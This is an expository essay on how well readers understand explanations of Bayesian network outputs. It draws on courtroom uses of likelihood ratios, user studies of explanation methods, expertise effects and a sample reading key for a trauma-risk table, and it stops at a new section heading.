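*Probable cause?* (Balding, 1997) describes the English trial of Denis Adams, whom a DNA match linked to a sexual assault. The victim testified that Adams did not look like her attacker, and he had an alibi. According to the prosecution, the match was 200 million times as probable if Adams was guilty as if he was innocent. The defence thought the ratio might be as low as 2 million. The jurors received calculators, and the statistician Peter Donnelly explained to them how to combine the ratio with the other evidence.

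Suppose, for example, that 200,000 men could have committed the crime, and that the alibi and the victim's testimony together have a likelihood ratio of 0.3. With the defence's figure for the DNA, the odds of guilt are

$$\frac{1}{200{,}000}\times 2{,}000{,}000\times 0.3=3$$

or 3 to 1, which is also the figure Balding gives for the low end of the defence's estimate. With the prosecution's figure they are 300 to 1.

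The jury convicted Adams, and the Court of Appeal ordered a retrial. At the retrial, the jurors got calculators and a form where they could enter their own probabilities and work out the result. One question was how likely the victim would be to say that Adams looked nothing like the attacker if Adams was the attacker. The second jury also convicted him, and his next appeal failed. In a passage that Fenton and Neil quote, the Court of Appeal complained that Bayes' theorem "plunges the jury into inappropriate and unnecessary realms of theory and complexity".

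Fenton blames such reactions on explanations from first principles. But the jurors at the retrial could have filled in the form without knowing why the formula works. They needed to understand each question and have some basis for answering it, and few people have had to estimate how often victims fail to recognise their attackers. Nobody knows whether the jurors used the form, so the verdict is not evidence of how well they understood it.

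The Court of Appeal preferred to give juries a count. If one person in 20 million has the matching DNA, about two or three other people in Britain would match, and the jury would have to decide from the remaining evidence whether the defendant is the guilty one. A count requires much less prior knowledge than the form did.

Dutch courts have dealt with analyses of entire criminal cases. Hampson and van Leeuwen count three cases in which one side presented such an analysis, twice the prosecution and once the defence. The courts relied on none of them. Mackor (2025), in *Bayesian Modelling of Criminal Cases as a Whole*, quotes the reasons from these and related rulings:

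- In 2015, the Court of Appeal in The Hague found that experts disagreed about which findings to include and how to estimate their probabilities.
- In 2016, a district court noted that the result depended heavily on how the expert had selected and weighed the evidence, and said that it would have selected and weighed it differently.
- In 2018, the Court of Appeal in 's-Hertogenbosch called parts of an expert's argument incomprehensible and warned that numbers create an appearance of objectivity.

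The judges mostly wanted to know where the expert's numbers came from and why the expert had left some findings out. They could not have learned this from a final probability, so the rulings support the premise that outputs lack some of the knowledge their readers need. None of the complaints was about arithmetic. Mackor repeats the comparison with a calculator but adds that it assumes a judge who has already put numbers on the evidence.

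The 2018 ruling also contains a mistake that a short statement might have prevented. The court objected that the Bayesian method treats all pieces of evidence as independent, given the hypotheses. Mackor points out that this is true only of a simplified version called "linear Bayes". Bayesian networks can represent connected evidence, such as the testimony of two witnesses who have talked to each other.

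Still, a full list of required knowledge would probably not have changed these decisions. The courts thought that weighing the evidence was the judge's job, and Mackor agrees that an expert who does it for the whole case takes over the judge's role. Even a judge can be criticized for reasoning with probabilities. Hunt and Mostyn (2019), a statistician and a judge, respond to criticism made on appeal of the judge's own use of probability. They defend a "therapeutic" role for Bayesian reasoning, in which it clears up confusions but does not define how courts find facts.

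Research on court cases gives better evidence that developers cannot presume the necessary knowledge. *Recognising and Avoiding Fallacies in Interpreting Statistical Evidence* (Prakken, 2021) refers to various studies in which people involved in court cases found statistical evidence very hard to interpret. Mackor gives the example of a Netherlands Forensic Institute report on a shoe print, which says that the findings are "much more likely" if the suspect's shoe made the print than if a similar shoe did. Many people, including judges, take this to mean that the suspect's shoe probably made the print. But if many people own such shoes, the prior odds might be 1 to 5,000. A likelihood ratio of 1,000 would then give posterior odds of 1 to 5, so another shoe would still be the more probable source.

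Misunderstandings of this kind can affect the law. In *R v T* (2010), the English Court of Appeal restricted the use of likelihood ratios for shoe prints. Open University course material quotes William Thompson, who calls the ruling "a judicial blunder" and thinks the judges misunderstood the evidence because they misunderstood Bayes' theorem.

### What authors overlook

The argument depends on writers knowing what knowledge their readers lack, but writers have used their own terms for so long that they may no longer notice them.

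Fenton's example with the blood type illustrates this. He writes that a juror's prior belief and the one-in-ten figure are all the program needs. But the calculation requires a third number, the probability of a match if the defendant is guilty:

$$\frac{0.4\times 0.1}{0.4\times 0.1+0.6\times 1}=0.0625$$

Fenton sets the probability of a match given guilt to 1 without saying so. This is safe in his example, because he says the blood is the criminal's. In a real case, the blood might belong to a bystander. If the chance of that were one half, the probability of a match given guilt would be 0.55, and the chance of innocence would be 10.8% instead of 6.25%. A juror who had read that two numbers were enough would not think to ask about this third one.

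Whole professions can have the same gap in understanding. According to *Forensic Statistics and Justice* (2014), a consensus statement on the use of statistics in court, lawyers are far from understanding the difference between proposing that courts reach their verdicts with Bayes' theorem and proposing only that they accept likelihood ratios from experts. The statement partly blames forensic statisticians, whose own language "often clouds the distinction".

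Butz and colleagues were looking for this problem, but their participants still had to ask about arrows, colours and percentages. Hampson and van Leeuwen found unclear labels in their own networks when they had to add numbers. One of them then reworded 13 variable names and redefined three variables.

So authors are poor judges of which terms will puzzle their readers, but they are often the only people who can say what the terms mean. The premise holds if people from the intended audience try the output and report what confuses them, and the author then explains it. An author who writes the list alone will probably leave out the things that matter most.

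### Feynman's magnets

A reader also needs some knowledge to understand a statement of required knowledge. If every explanation needs such a statement, the statement would seem to need one too, and so on without end.

*A multi-component framework for the analysis and design of explainable artificial intelligence* (Atakishiyev, Babiker and colleagues, 2020) recounts a 1983 BBC interview in which the physicist Richard Feynman was asked why two magnets repel each other. Feynman replied that a proper answer would depend on what the interviewer already knew, and that any answer could lead to another question, indefinitely. He also refused to compare magnetic attraction to rubber bands. Rubber bands pull back because of electrical forces, which are closely related to the forces he was asked to explain, so the comparison would only have seemed to help.

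Feynman did roughly what Butz and colleagues ask of developers. He told the interviewer that the answer required physics the interviewer didn't know. This failed to explain magnets, since the interviewer still didn't know why they repel. But he had learned that he was missing something and roughly where to find it, whereas a comparison with rubber bands would have satisfied him while leaving him mistaken.

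The endless questions in the interview are about the world. One can always ask why the forces behave as they do, and physics may have no final answer. A reading key, however, can stop once readers can answer the question they have about the output. For example, the key can explain that "level 1" lists the findings that changed the result most, and that a "finding" is something somebody has observed. By then it has reached words that every intended reader knows.

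People can also recognise a requirement they don't meet. Stating that a university course requires calculus can help students who know no calculus, because they learn that the course is not for them. This works less well for a word like "likelihood", which readers may think they already understand. In such cases, a test question would be safer, such as why odds of 1 to 19 mean a 5% chance. Readers who can't answer it should ask for a different explanation.

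### Stating a need without meeting it

Stating what readers need to know doesn't teach it to them. Fenton and Neil report that even after they made all their assumptions clear, most lay people still thought the previous conviction cast doubt on the acquittal. Their report gives no numbers, and some of those people may have disagreed with the assumptions rather than misunderstood them. But together, the report and the complaints about "levels" and "infinite", which the survey's keys did not prevent, are good reason to expect that stating a requirement will help little on its own.

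The objection would be serious if the statement were only for the person who reads the output, but a paper that proposes a method has other readers. A hospital considering the program can check whether its doctors have the required knowledge and, if not, train them or choose another program. Researchers can recruit suitable participants for a test. A developer who wants the program to adapt to its readers also needs to know what each version requires.

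### Incomplete, or given to the wrong person

"Incomplete" is an odd word for an explanation that is correct and that the right reader would understand at once. Butz and colleagues do not use the word. Atakishiyev and colleagues rank explanations on a scale from 0 to 4 and consider the recipient's knowledge only from level 3 upwards. An explanation that ignores the recipient's knowledge would still be an explanation on this scale, but at a lower level.

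A railway timetable in French can be complete even if a tourist needs a translation or a dictionary to read it. It would be incomplete if some of the departure times had an asterisk that no note explained, because even passengers who read French couldn't tell whether those trains run on Sundays.

The line of odds from the lung cancer network is like the French timetable, because any statistics textbook explains odds and likelihood ratios. A hospital that gives the line to patients has chosen the wrong readers. "Partially support" and the nine phrases on Butz's probability scale are like the asterisk, because even a professor of statistics would need the people who defined them to explain what they mean. Knowing statistics also wouldn't tell a reader where an expert's numbers came from, which is what the judges asked.

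The argument therefore supports only a weaker conclusion. An explanation is incomplete if its makers leave out something that readers need and can learn only from them. If readers lack knowledge they could get elsewhere, the explanation may be unsuitable for them, and saying so would help, but nothing is missing from it.

### The claim that survives

A paper that proposes an explanation method should define every term and symbol specific to that method. It should also list the general knowledge readers need for the questions the method is supposed to answer, such as how to use odds. Some of those readers should try the method's output before the author decides what knowledge to list.

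The Netherlands Forensic Institute does part of this. According to Mackor, it published a supplement in 2017 that explains its method and the scale behind its phrases. On that scale, "much more likely" means 100 to 10,000 times more likely. An individual report can then use the phrase without defining it. Judges may still read it the wrong way round, but any reader can look up what it means.

Only information that changes from case to case has to appear in every output, because a paper cannot give it in advance. The colour of a node in Elvira depends on which earlier case the user has chosen for comparison, so the printout should identify that case. A network's sources also differ between applications, and the judges who asked about them could not have found the answer in a paper about the method. Outputs passed on to untrained readers need to include more. A patient who receives a table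 from a doctor is unlikely to look for the paper behind it, so the key has to be on the same page as the table.

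## What it costs to teach the reader first

A short key is enough to define "level 1", but people who don't know how conditional probability works, or why an X-ray result is evidence about a patient's habits, need a lesson. Researchers who test explanations of Bayesian networks often begin by giving participants one, and it can take up a large part of the session.

Teaching the reader first takes time. Half an hour of learning comes to about seven seconds per explanation over a year for a doctor who reads one every working day, but a patient or juror who reads only one spends the full half hour preparing for it. Lessons also don't work for everyone. Some people finish with a wrong idea of what a node or an arrow stands for and misread the output. Others fail a test or give up, and get nothing from the explanation.

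Developers bear little of the burden of teaching readers. They design the output once, and readers or their employers supply the time to learn how to read it. If a doctor misreads an explanation, the patient may be harmed.

The cost of teaching readers is often hard to see in experiments, because researchers pay participants for their time and usually give everyone the same lesson. Comparing participants who then see an explanation with those who don't shows what the explanation adds for people who have had the lesson. That comparison is sensible, because nobody expects an explanation to work for readers who lack the prior knowledge it requires. But a hospital that installs the program without the lesson can't count on the same benefit. Researchers could measure how much the lesson matters by letting some participants skip it, but neither of the two studies with the most participants, by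 Babakov and colleagues and by Nyberg and colleagues, did so.

### Explanations built from factor arguments

Babakov and colleagues tested explanations made with the method of Sevilla and colleagues, which describes how evidence travels through a network. The method builds explanations from *factor arguments*. A factor argument is a route, or several joined routes, from one or more findings to the target variable. At each step, the program calculates how much the information so far changes the odds of the next variable. The change in the target's odds is the strength of the argument, and the program presents the strongest arguments first.

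In the lung cancer network, a positive X-ray multiplies the odds of cancer by 4.5, and shortness of breath multiplies them by 0.65 / 0.30, or about 2.2. Multiplying the prior odds by both factors gives the same 10.3% probability as the full calculation, so the program can present the two findings as separate arguments.

This doesn't always work. Suppose a safe opens only if someone has turned both of its keys, and each key has an independent 50% chance of having been turned. The odds that the safe is open are 1 to 3. Learning that one key has been turned makes them even, so each key seems to multiply the odds by 3. Treating the keys as separate arguments would give

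$$\frac{1}{3}\times 3\times 3=3$$

or a 75% chance that the safe is open, when it is certainly open. The program checks for such cases by comparing the product of the separate effects with the joint effect. If they differ by more than a set amount, it describes the routes together.

The method is an approximation. On seven networks with up to 37 variables, its probabilities differed from those of a standard algorithm by 7 to 14 percentage points on average, although the two sets were in nearly the same order. A reader who has learned to combine the strengths of the arguments therefore won't always get the probability shown on the screen.

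### A lesson, a video and a quiz

Babakov and colleagues recruited 124 people online. The researchers describe the participants as members of the general public, though all had completed at least technical or community college. Most had little experience with Bayesian networks.

The lesson used an eight-variable network about lung disease to explain nodes, arrows and probability tables. It covered reasoning from cause to effect and from effect to cause, and ended with a video of probabilities changing as someone entered evidence. Participants then took a five-question multiple-choice quiz. The first two questions mainly checked whether they had been paying attention, and the other three were about networks.

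| Question | Correct answers | Most common mistake |
|---|---|---|
| What is the study for? | 95.9% | – |
| What does a Bayesian network help to model? | 98.3% | – |
| Which of these is an example of a node? | 65.3% | "The probability that a patient has lung cancer" (22 people) |
| Which causal statement fits the diagram? | 84.3% | Shortness of breath causes lung cancer (10 people) |
| Can an abnormal X-ray affect other variables? | 85.1% | No, because no arrows leave the X-ray (15 people) |

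Half of the participants got full marks, but about a third couldn't pick out a node minutes after learning what one was. The correct answer was a patient living in a polluted area. The 22 people who chose a probability had confused a node with the number the network assigns to it. This confusion makes it hard to follow a text about how a finding changes a node's probability.

The 85% for the last question may overstate how well participants understood the lesson. The correct option repeated the lesson's point that probabilities can change "even against the direction of the arrows", so participants only had to recognise it. Someone guessing also had a one in three chance of being right. Nobody took the quiz before the lesson, so the scores don't show how much participants learned from it.

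### Who was left after the quiz

In the main part of the study, each participant saw a prediction about a car accident, first without an explanation and then with one. Before analysing the ratings, Babakov and colleagues removed 36 people: two who rushed through with meaningless answers, one who used AI to write answers, eight who finished in under 15 minutes, and 25 who scored less than 4 out of 5 on the quiz. That left 88 people, or 71% of those who took part.

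Most of the 25 low scorers don't look careless, although researchers who recruit online have good reason to remove participants who are. The quiz figures match the 121 people who remained after the first three exclusions, and those people gave only seven wrong answers to the two attention questions. So at least 18 of the 25 low scorers got both of those right and lost their marks on the questions about networks. The lesson didn't work for these readers, and their ratings of the explanation would have been useful.

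The filter also let some misunderstandings through. Forty-two people got the node question wrong, so even if they included all 25 low scorers and all eight fast finishers, at least nine of the remaining 88 began the main task without knowing what a node was.

Babakov and colleagues conclude that members of the general public "can effectively engage" with basic concepts and reasoning tasks. The quiz results suggest that most educated adults can answer simple questions about a small network right after a lesson. Many also gave thoughtful comments, asking where the initial probabilities came from, how the program had chosen its routes, and why the starting assumption was that an accident had caused no damage. But the ratings come from people who had passed the quiz, so they can't show how the public would respond to the same explanation without the lesson.

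### Ratings that answer different questions

Most of the 88 participants agreed that the explanation was clear, helped them understand how the probabilities affected the prediction, and increased their trust. Babakov and colleagues write that explanations "significantly improved" understanding and trust compared with unexplained predictions, but report no significance test.

It is hard to see what such a test would compare, because participants rated different things before and after the explanation. Before it, they rated whether the prediction was clear, whether it was well justified and whether they needed an explanation. Afterwards, they rated three statements about the explanation. Someone could give the prediction 4 out of 5 for clarity and the explanation 5 out of 5 without having understood the prediction any better.

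Most participants agreed that they needed an explanation. But the lesson had already explained why explanations are necessary for using Bayesian networks, and the first quiz question had checked that participants knew they were there to evaluate explanations. Many may have wanted an explanation anyway, but the lesson and quiz strongly suggested that they should.

An earlier, smaller study by Sevilla and colleagues allows a better comparison, because participants rated the same statements for every format. On a five-point scale for understanding, factor arguments scored 4.1, compared with 3.24 for a plain description of how the probability had changed and 3.15 for the revised table by Kyrimi and colleagues. Both differences were statistically significant.

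The 25 participants in that study had backgrounds in computer science and engineering, and they too began with an introduction to Bayesian networks. Sevilla and colleagues excluded four of them (16%) for spending less than 30 seconds on a page or for comments showing that they hadn't understood the task. Since this was a technical group, the share could well be higher among hospital patients.

### Two tutorials and a pass mark

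Nyberg and colleagues tested understanding with questions that had right and wrong answers. Participants first took a tutorial on a small network about a car battery and had to answer at least half of its questions correctly to continue. Fifty-five people timed out, dropped out or failed. The remaining 124 were roughly 70% of those who started.

The researchers then randomly assigned these people to four groups. One group got explanations in text, another got colours and animations, a third got both and the last got neither. Each group took a second tutorial on its own version of the display before answering questions about two fictional cases. One case was about a drug given to rats, and the other was about the skin condition that people can catch at a beach. Half of the participants took more than 54 minutes to finish the whole session.

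The study randomly assigned people to groups after they had reached the pass mark, so the comparison between groups is fair, but it applies only to people who pass. The study doesn't separate those who failed from those who lost interest. Participants earned £3 for the first tutorial, another £3 for the main part and 25p for each correct answer, which gave them a reason to stay. Patients aren't paid to read an explanation, but they may care far more about the result.

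The table below shows how much each kind of explanation helped. Each figure is an odds ratio, which is the odds of a correct answer with the explanation divided by the odds without it.

| What the question asked | Text | Colours and animations | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| How much a finding changes the target | 10.1 | 5.6 | 13.5 |
| How one finding alters the effect of another | 3.9 | 2.7 | 5.2 |
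| How much each path contributes | 4.1 | 4.6 | 9.1 |
| What a further finding would do, using what the paths show | No detectable benefit | No detectable benefit | No detectable benefit |

An odds ratio of 13.5 means the odds of a correct answer are 13.5 times as high, not that there are 13.5 times as many correct answers. Someone with a 40% chance of answering correctly without an explanation has odds of 2 to 3. Multiplying those odds by 13.5 gives 9 to 1, which is a 90% chance. In the first three rows, the benefits ranged from 0.21 to 0.51 of a mark per question.

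These effects are large. The explanations didn't help with questions that participants could answer from the story alone, so the groups that received them don't seem to have been simply better at the task. Each case also had two versions with different correct answers, which made it harder to succeed through common sense.

If the 55 people who left before reaching the explanations would have gained nothing, the largest benefit would shrink from 0.51 of a mark to about 0.35 when averaged over everyone who started. This estimate is pessimistic, because some of the 55 may have left for reasons unrelated to the difficulty.

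Text and animations together worked better than animations alone for questions about findings. Nyberg and colleagues also report that the combination worked better than text alone for questions about paths, but their appendix gives a p-value of 0.075 for that comparison, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

### Questions that went beyond the explanation

In the last row of the table, participants had to work out something new from what they had read. One question about the skin condition asked what would happen if they also found out that the person had eaten a certain ice cream, which shops in the story sold mainly at the beach. The explanation had traced the path from sunscreen through the beach to the skin condition. Participants had to realise that eating the ice cream was also evidence of a visit to the beach, and then follow the path from the beach to the skin condition.

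The other questions were much closer to the wording of the explanations. One, for example, asked whether a path "greatly", "moderately" or "slightly" increased the probability of the condition, and the text contained "greatly increases". Nyberg and colleagues acknowledge that participants could take such answers quite directly from the text. Finding the right sentence is a useful skill, and people without an explanation couldn't do it. But a doctor deciding whether to order another test needs the kind of reasoning the ice cream question required.

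Nyberg and colleagues attribute the lack of benefit to the limited training. They may be right, but the study didn't test this, because nobody in it had more training. It also included only three questions of this type, too few to detect a small benefit reliably. And the researchers had removed two normal functions of the software, so participants couldn't enter new findings or look at the probability tables. With ordinary software, a participant could have entered the ice cream and watched the probability change, without understanding why.

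*Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* (2023) reports a similar limit with LIME and SHAP, two widely used methods that show how much each input contributed to a prediction. About three quarters of the 46 participants said the information wasn't enough to judge a new case.

### Knowing the network and knowing the display

Nyberg and colleagues also compared participants' scores in the two tutorials with their later performance. Scores in the first tutorial, on Bayesian networks in general, were only weakly related to performance. Scores in the second, on the display, predicted it better.

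Participants also found the tutorial on the display easier, by about half a point on a five-point difficulty scale. These results might suggest that readers should spend more time learning what the colours and phrases mean and less on how networks work. If so, much of the teaching would be unnecessary.

The correlation only weakly supports the claim. The questions in the second tutorial resembled those in the main part, and participants answered both with the same display. Scores on a practice test usually predict scores on the real test well, whatever people learned from the practice. The practice score also depended partly on which display a participant had received, and a more helpful display would raise both the practice score and the final one.

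The 50% pass mark also distorts the comparison. Anyone who scored below it in the first tutorial left the study, so the remaining scores were bunched together. The middle half of participants scored between 71% and 88% in the first tutorial and between 55% and 91% in the second. When scores differ less, they usually predict less. Height, for example, is a poor guide to who scores most in a professional basketball team, because most of the players are tall. Knowledge of networks might have mattered much more among all the people who started.

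The study's main analysis gives another reason for caution. It adjusted for the score in the first tutorial but not for the score in the second, which Nyberg and colleagues say had no impact there. They could settle the matter by comparing participants given only the tutorial on networks with participants given only the one on the display.

### Readers who already know the field

An alternative to teaching readers first is to give explanations only to people who already have the right background. Studies of other kinds of AI explanations suggest that this helps, but less than one might hope.

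Kaur, Nori and colleagues (2020), in *Interpreting Interpretability*, surveyed 197 people with experience in machine learning. Each used either SHAP or a simpler type of model whose predictions are sums of separate contributions from each input. They had access to a tutorial on the tool. Near the end, the researchers asked what the charts' axes represented. At most 5.6% accurately described the score axis on any chart, and around half didn't understand it at all. Many of these people thought the scores were the model's predictions.

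The standard was strict, since merely repeating the label "Score" didn't count as accurate. People with access to a tutorial also may not have read it. Even so, developers had built the tools for these people.

In a smaller part of the study, Kaur and colleagues gave 11 data scientists a model that predicted whether someone had a high income, and hid six problems in its data. For example, they changed the age of one in ten high earners to 38, which produced a spike in the chart at that age. Only four of the 11 noticed that something was wrong. One wrote, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it". On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence in their understanding at 5.6 out of 7.

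In the survey, people who had used machine learning for longer, or used it more in their daily work, read the charts more accurately. Those with longer experience were also less willing to deploy the faulty model. *Predictability and Comprehensibility in Post-Hoc XAI Methods* likewise found that more experienced participants interpreted SHAP better. Background knowledge therefore seems to reduce misreading, but a developer can't assume that experts have understood an output.

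Background knowledge can also cause mistakes. In *The Who in XAI* (2024), Ehsan, Passi and colleagues showed videos of three robots to 96 students on an AI course and 83 people with no background in AI. The robots carried out the same actions, but one gave reasons for them, another only announced them ("I will move right"), and the third displayed rows of unlabeled numbers. These numbers were the program's estimates of how good each possible action was, and didn't show why one action was better than another.

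The students found the robot with the numbers harder to understand than the one that announced its actions, but ranked it more intelligent. Many believed they could use the numbers to find faults in the robot, even though they didn't know what the numbers meant. People without a background in AI didn't expect to use the numbers, but some took them as a sign of intelligence precisely because they couldn't understand them.

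The students had recently taken exams on the technique that produced these numbers, but only a small minority worked out that each number belonged to an action, which a label would have made clear immediately.

Ehsan and colleagues measured how people ranked the robots but did not test whether people understood them. The two groups were similar in age and level of education, but the students came from a single university course and the others from an online marketplace for paid tasks, so the groups may have differed in more than their knowledge of AI.

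### When help gets in the way

Educational psychologists have found that guidance that helps beginners can hinder people who already know the material. They call this the *expertise reversal effect*. A common explanation is that experts have to read instructions they don't need and reconcile them with what they already know, which takes attention away from the task. For example, the single line of odds for the positive X-ray is enough for an epidemiologist. A page that explains odds, introduces 10,000 imaginary patients and counts the positive X-rays would help most patients, but the epidemiologist would have to search it for the likelihood ratio.

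A recent study of AI explanations gives some support for this but does not show a reversal. In *ContextualSHAP* (2025), lay readers and doctors rated SHAP charts alone, with general text, and with text written for the context. Lay readers gained most from the text written for the context, while doctors rated it barely better than the general text.

However, these are only ratings, and a smaller benefit is not the same as harm. Experts may also give lower ratings because they notice more faults. To show a reversal, a study would have to find that the same explanation improves novices' performance and worsens experts' performance.

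The closest result comes from *Evaluating XAI Support From A Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning Policy in Human-Agent Collaboration* (2026), in which people played a cooperative video game with an AI partner. The 24 who received explanations of what the AI was doing scored 114 points on average and the 14 who didn't scored 125, but the difference wasn't statistically significant (p = 0.087). Most were experienced players who may have worked out the best strategy by themselves, though without a group of beginners the study can't show that experience was the reason for the result.

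*A Comprehensive Perspective on Explainable AI across the Machine Learning Workflow* (2025) reports a study in which explanations improved understanding of a program's learning process only among machine learning experts. The review also notes that the results of user studies in this field often conflict. Some conflict is to be expected if explanations require different amounts of prior knowledge. A technical explanation may help only experts because nobody else can understand it, while a simple one may help mainly beginners because experts already know what it contains.

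A lesson before the explanation can also waste the time of readers who already know the material. Nyberg and colleagues gave both tutorials to everyone who continued, including the 28 people who rated their experience with Bayesian networks as medium. For some of them, much of the first tutorial may have been unnecessary.

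## Stating the requirement, teaching it or adapting to the reader

Suppose a hospital buys a program that produces Kyrimi and Marsh's three-level table, but the hospital expects some of its doctors to misread the table. It can tell them what knowledge the table requires, teach them what they don't know, or look for a program that writes differently for different readers.

| Response | What it depends on | How it can fail |
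|---|---|---|
| Stating | An author who knows which terms puzzle readers | Readers skip the statement, or learn that they lack something and have no way to get it |
| Teaching | The reader's time and a test of whether the lesson worked | Readers give up, or pass the test and still misread a new case |
| Adapting | Correct information about the reader | The program misjudges the reader, who doesn't notice |

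### A form that asks about background knowledge

A year before Butz and colleagues called for statements of prior knowledge, *Explainability Fact Sheets* (Sokol and Flach, 2020) proposed a standard form for describing every explanation method. The form covers what kinds of model the method works with, how people use it, how easy its explanations are to follow, what they might reveal about private data, and how researchers have tested it.

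In the form's "explanation audience" item, developers state the level and type of background knowledge a reader needs. They should separate knowledge of machine learning from knowledge of the subject. Related items cover whether the reader has to understand the model's inner workings and whether the explanation is causal. If it isn't causal, the developer should tell readers, because they will be tempted to treat it as causal. Sokol and Flach filled in a sample form for LIME, and they suggest that developers also use it as a checklist while designing a method.

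It is easy to give a true but unhelpful answer to the audience item. For the three-level table, a developer could write "emergency medicine and basic statistics", which wouldn't have helped the clinician who asked how a haemothorax could be both "very important" and only "partially supporting". A useful answer has to list and define the method's own terms, which the item doesn't mention.

### A specimen statement for the three-level table

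The sample below is for the revised version of the table by Kyrimi and colleagues, whose example is the patient with an 11% likelihood of coagulopathy. At level 2, the table gives this patient a 95% likelihood of normal perfusion, described as a 26% increase over the average patient, and a 49% likelihood of a severe injury score, described as a 230% increase.

| Item | Statement |
|---|---|
| Intended reader | A doctor who treats trauma patients in an emergency department |
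| Assumed facts | What coagulopathy, perfusion and the listed tests are, and how a relative increase differs from an increase in percentage points |
| "Average trauma call patient" | The network's estimate before anyone enters findings about this patient |
| "Risk" and "likelihood" | Both mean probability, even the probability of something good, such as normal perfusion |
| "INCREASE" | A relative increase over the average patient |
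| "Support" | The finding moves the probability in the same direction as all the findings together. If the patient's risk is below average, supporting factors lower it |
| "Very important" | Removing this finding alone would change the prediction more than removing all the findings. Only supporting factors can get this label |
| "Partially support" | The variable has more than two values. The finding moves some of them in the same direction as all the findings together and others in the opposite direction, and the first effect is larger |
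| Symbols | Capital letters mark words that the program fills in for each patient. They are not warnings |
| What the table cannot answer | Whether a supporting factor is stronger than a non-supporting one, whether an unlisted finding matters, and what treatment to give |
| Check question | Normal perfusion has a likelihood of 95%, a 26% increase. How likely is it in an average trauma patient? |
| Answer | About 75%, because 0.95 / 1.26 ≈ 0.75. A reader who answers 69% has subtracted percentage points |

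The check question is about a number because a trauma doctor could answer many other questions without the table. For example, most doctors would know that a normal lactate value is reassuring, so a correct answer about lactate wouldn't show that they had understood the word "support".

Some entries reveal problems that a definition can't fix. The program puts supporting and non-supporting factors in separate lists and ranks each list from strongest to weakest. A doctor therefore can't tell whether this patient's blood pressure, which counts against coagulopathy, outweighs the high energy of the injury, which counts towards it. The label "very important" doesn't help, because only supporting factors can receive it.

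Unlisted findings can also matter. Kyrimi and colleagues illustrate their selection rule with six findings that together give a prediction of 20%. By their rule, the program would list three of them. Without one of the findings it leaves out, the prediction would be 15%.

"Partially support" is the most misleading of these terms. In the example, the absence of a long bone fracture "partially supports" the increased risk of a severe injury score, which most readers would take to mean that it raises the risk somewhat. But the definition compares the finding's effects on all the values of the injury score, so a finding could lower the probability of a severe score and still get this label, as long as it moved the other values far enough in the same direction as the rest of the evidence. A developer who had to write this down for doctors might decide to change the label instead, which is a good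 reason to write the statement before releasing the program.

The full statement belongs in the manual and in the doctors' introduction to the program. The table needs only a line or two, such as "increases are relative to the average trauma patient".

### What the law requires

In February 2025, the EU Court of Justice held in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22) that a customer refused a mobile phone contract after an automated credit assessment was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how the assessment had used their personal data. The Court said a complex formula would not be enough. Such a formula can be interpretable to a statistician, so the ruling requires something closer to what this report calls understandable output.

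The EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to come with instructions that are comprehensible to the organisations using them. A hospital, for example, would get the instructions, but its patients might never see them. Leue and colleagues cite an analysis by Walke and colleagues, who found the Act's rules too abstract to yield specific measures of explainability.

An explanation may also help people in a legal dispute even if they don't understand it. In *The explanation dialogues* (2025), a study of what experts expect from explanations under EU data protection law, one participant called a SHAP chart "too difficult for me". The study records the view that customers could contest a decision without understanding the explanation, because they would know where to inquire further. That may be enough to start a complaint, but a patient choosing a treatment needs to understand more.

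### When a reading key is enough

A reading key is usually enough for readers who understand a concept and only need to learn the word or symbol for it. For example, a doctor who understands relative increases needs only a note that "26% INCREASE" is relative. But someone who does not know what a likelihood ratio is needs a lesson before a key explaining "infinite" can help.

A key can help readers answer a question that takes one look-up, such as what a dark green arrow means. It helps much less when they have to combine several steps, as in the question about ice cream and the beach that participants in Nyberg and colleagues' study got wrong.

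A key is also useless if the output lacks the information it refers to. Nyberg and colleagues gave all four of their groups a scale showing what phrases such as "moderately increases" meant. The group without explanations still did much worse than the others on questions about contributions, because nothing on the screen showed how much each finding contributed.

That group also rated the program harder to use, giving it 50 points out of 100, compared with 57 to 60 from the groups with explanations. Nearly all of this difference was associated with how many questions people had answered correctly, even though nobody had told them their marks. These participants therefore seem to have had some sense of how they were doing, although people can badly misjudge how well they understand something.

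A *worked example* can teach readers how to carry out a step that a definition only names. The count of 10,000 patients in the lung cancer network shows why the probability of cancer is still only 5% after a positive X-ray. A teacher could then ask for the same count after a negative X-ray. About 12 of the 116 patients with cancer would test negative, as would about 7,907 of the patients without it, so about 12 of the 7,919 patients with a negative result would have cancer.

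A program can create such exercises from the network. Lacave and Díez describe BANTER, a 1990s program that generates cases from a medical network and prompts the user for a diagnosis or the best test to do next. A hospital could train its doctors this way on the same network they will later use. But learning from BANTER itself requires an elementary understanding of probability, and Lacave and Díez report that its written explanations are hard to understand. Other researchers extended the program partly for that reason.

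Good teaching material can include visuals as well as text. Most participants in the study by Sevilla and colleagues found visual tips very helpful for following the written explanations. However, diagrams have their own conventions, which readers may also need to learn.

### What a program can know about its reader

Lacave and Díez describe three ways a program can deal with differences between users. The simplest is to have no user model. The developers have one kind of reader in mind, such as a beginner or an expert, and every user gets the same explanation.

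Another option is a scale, usually "novice, advanced, expert". A program could in theory work out where a user belongs, but in practice users generally have to classify themselves when they start. The most demanding option is a *dynamic* model, which records what a particular user knows and changes as the user shows they have learned something.

A program that adapts its explanations to the reader would need separate scales for knowledge of the subject and knowledge of the reasoning method. Even three categories on each scale would make nine kinds of reader. The program would need a suitable explanation for each kind, and its developers would need to know what prior knowledge each explanation requires.

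In their 2002 review, Lacave and Díez found that no explanation method for Bayesian networks took the user's knowledge into account, even with a simple scale, though some older rule-based systems did. *Explaining Bayesian decisions appropriate to users' levels of expertise* (2022), a thesis, proposes a formal way to fill this gap. Users indicate their level of domain knowledge, and the program uses this when choosing which justification to give. But their answer doesn't show how well they know the reasoning method.

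Self-classification is also unreliable because people can be confident about an output they have misread, as the data scientists in the study by Kaur and colleagues were. Such readers would choose the expert version. A check question like the one in the specimen would be a better guide to what they know, if they are willing to answer it.

A program doesn't have to estimate what its users know if it lets them choose the amount of detail, for example by setting an importance threshold. This works well for readers who know what they are missing. But if a reader doesn't understand a word such as "support", lowering the threshold will only add more sentences containing it.

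### An argument generator with two networks

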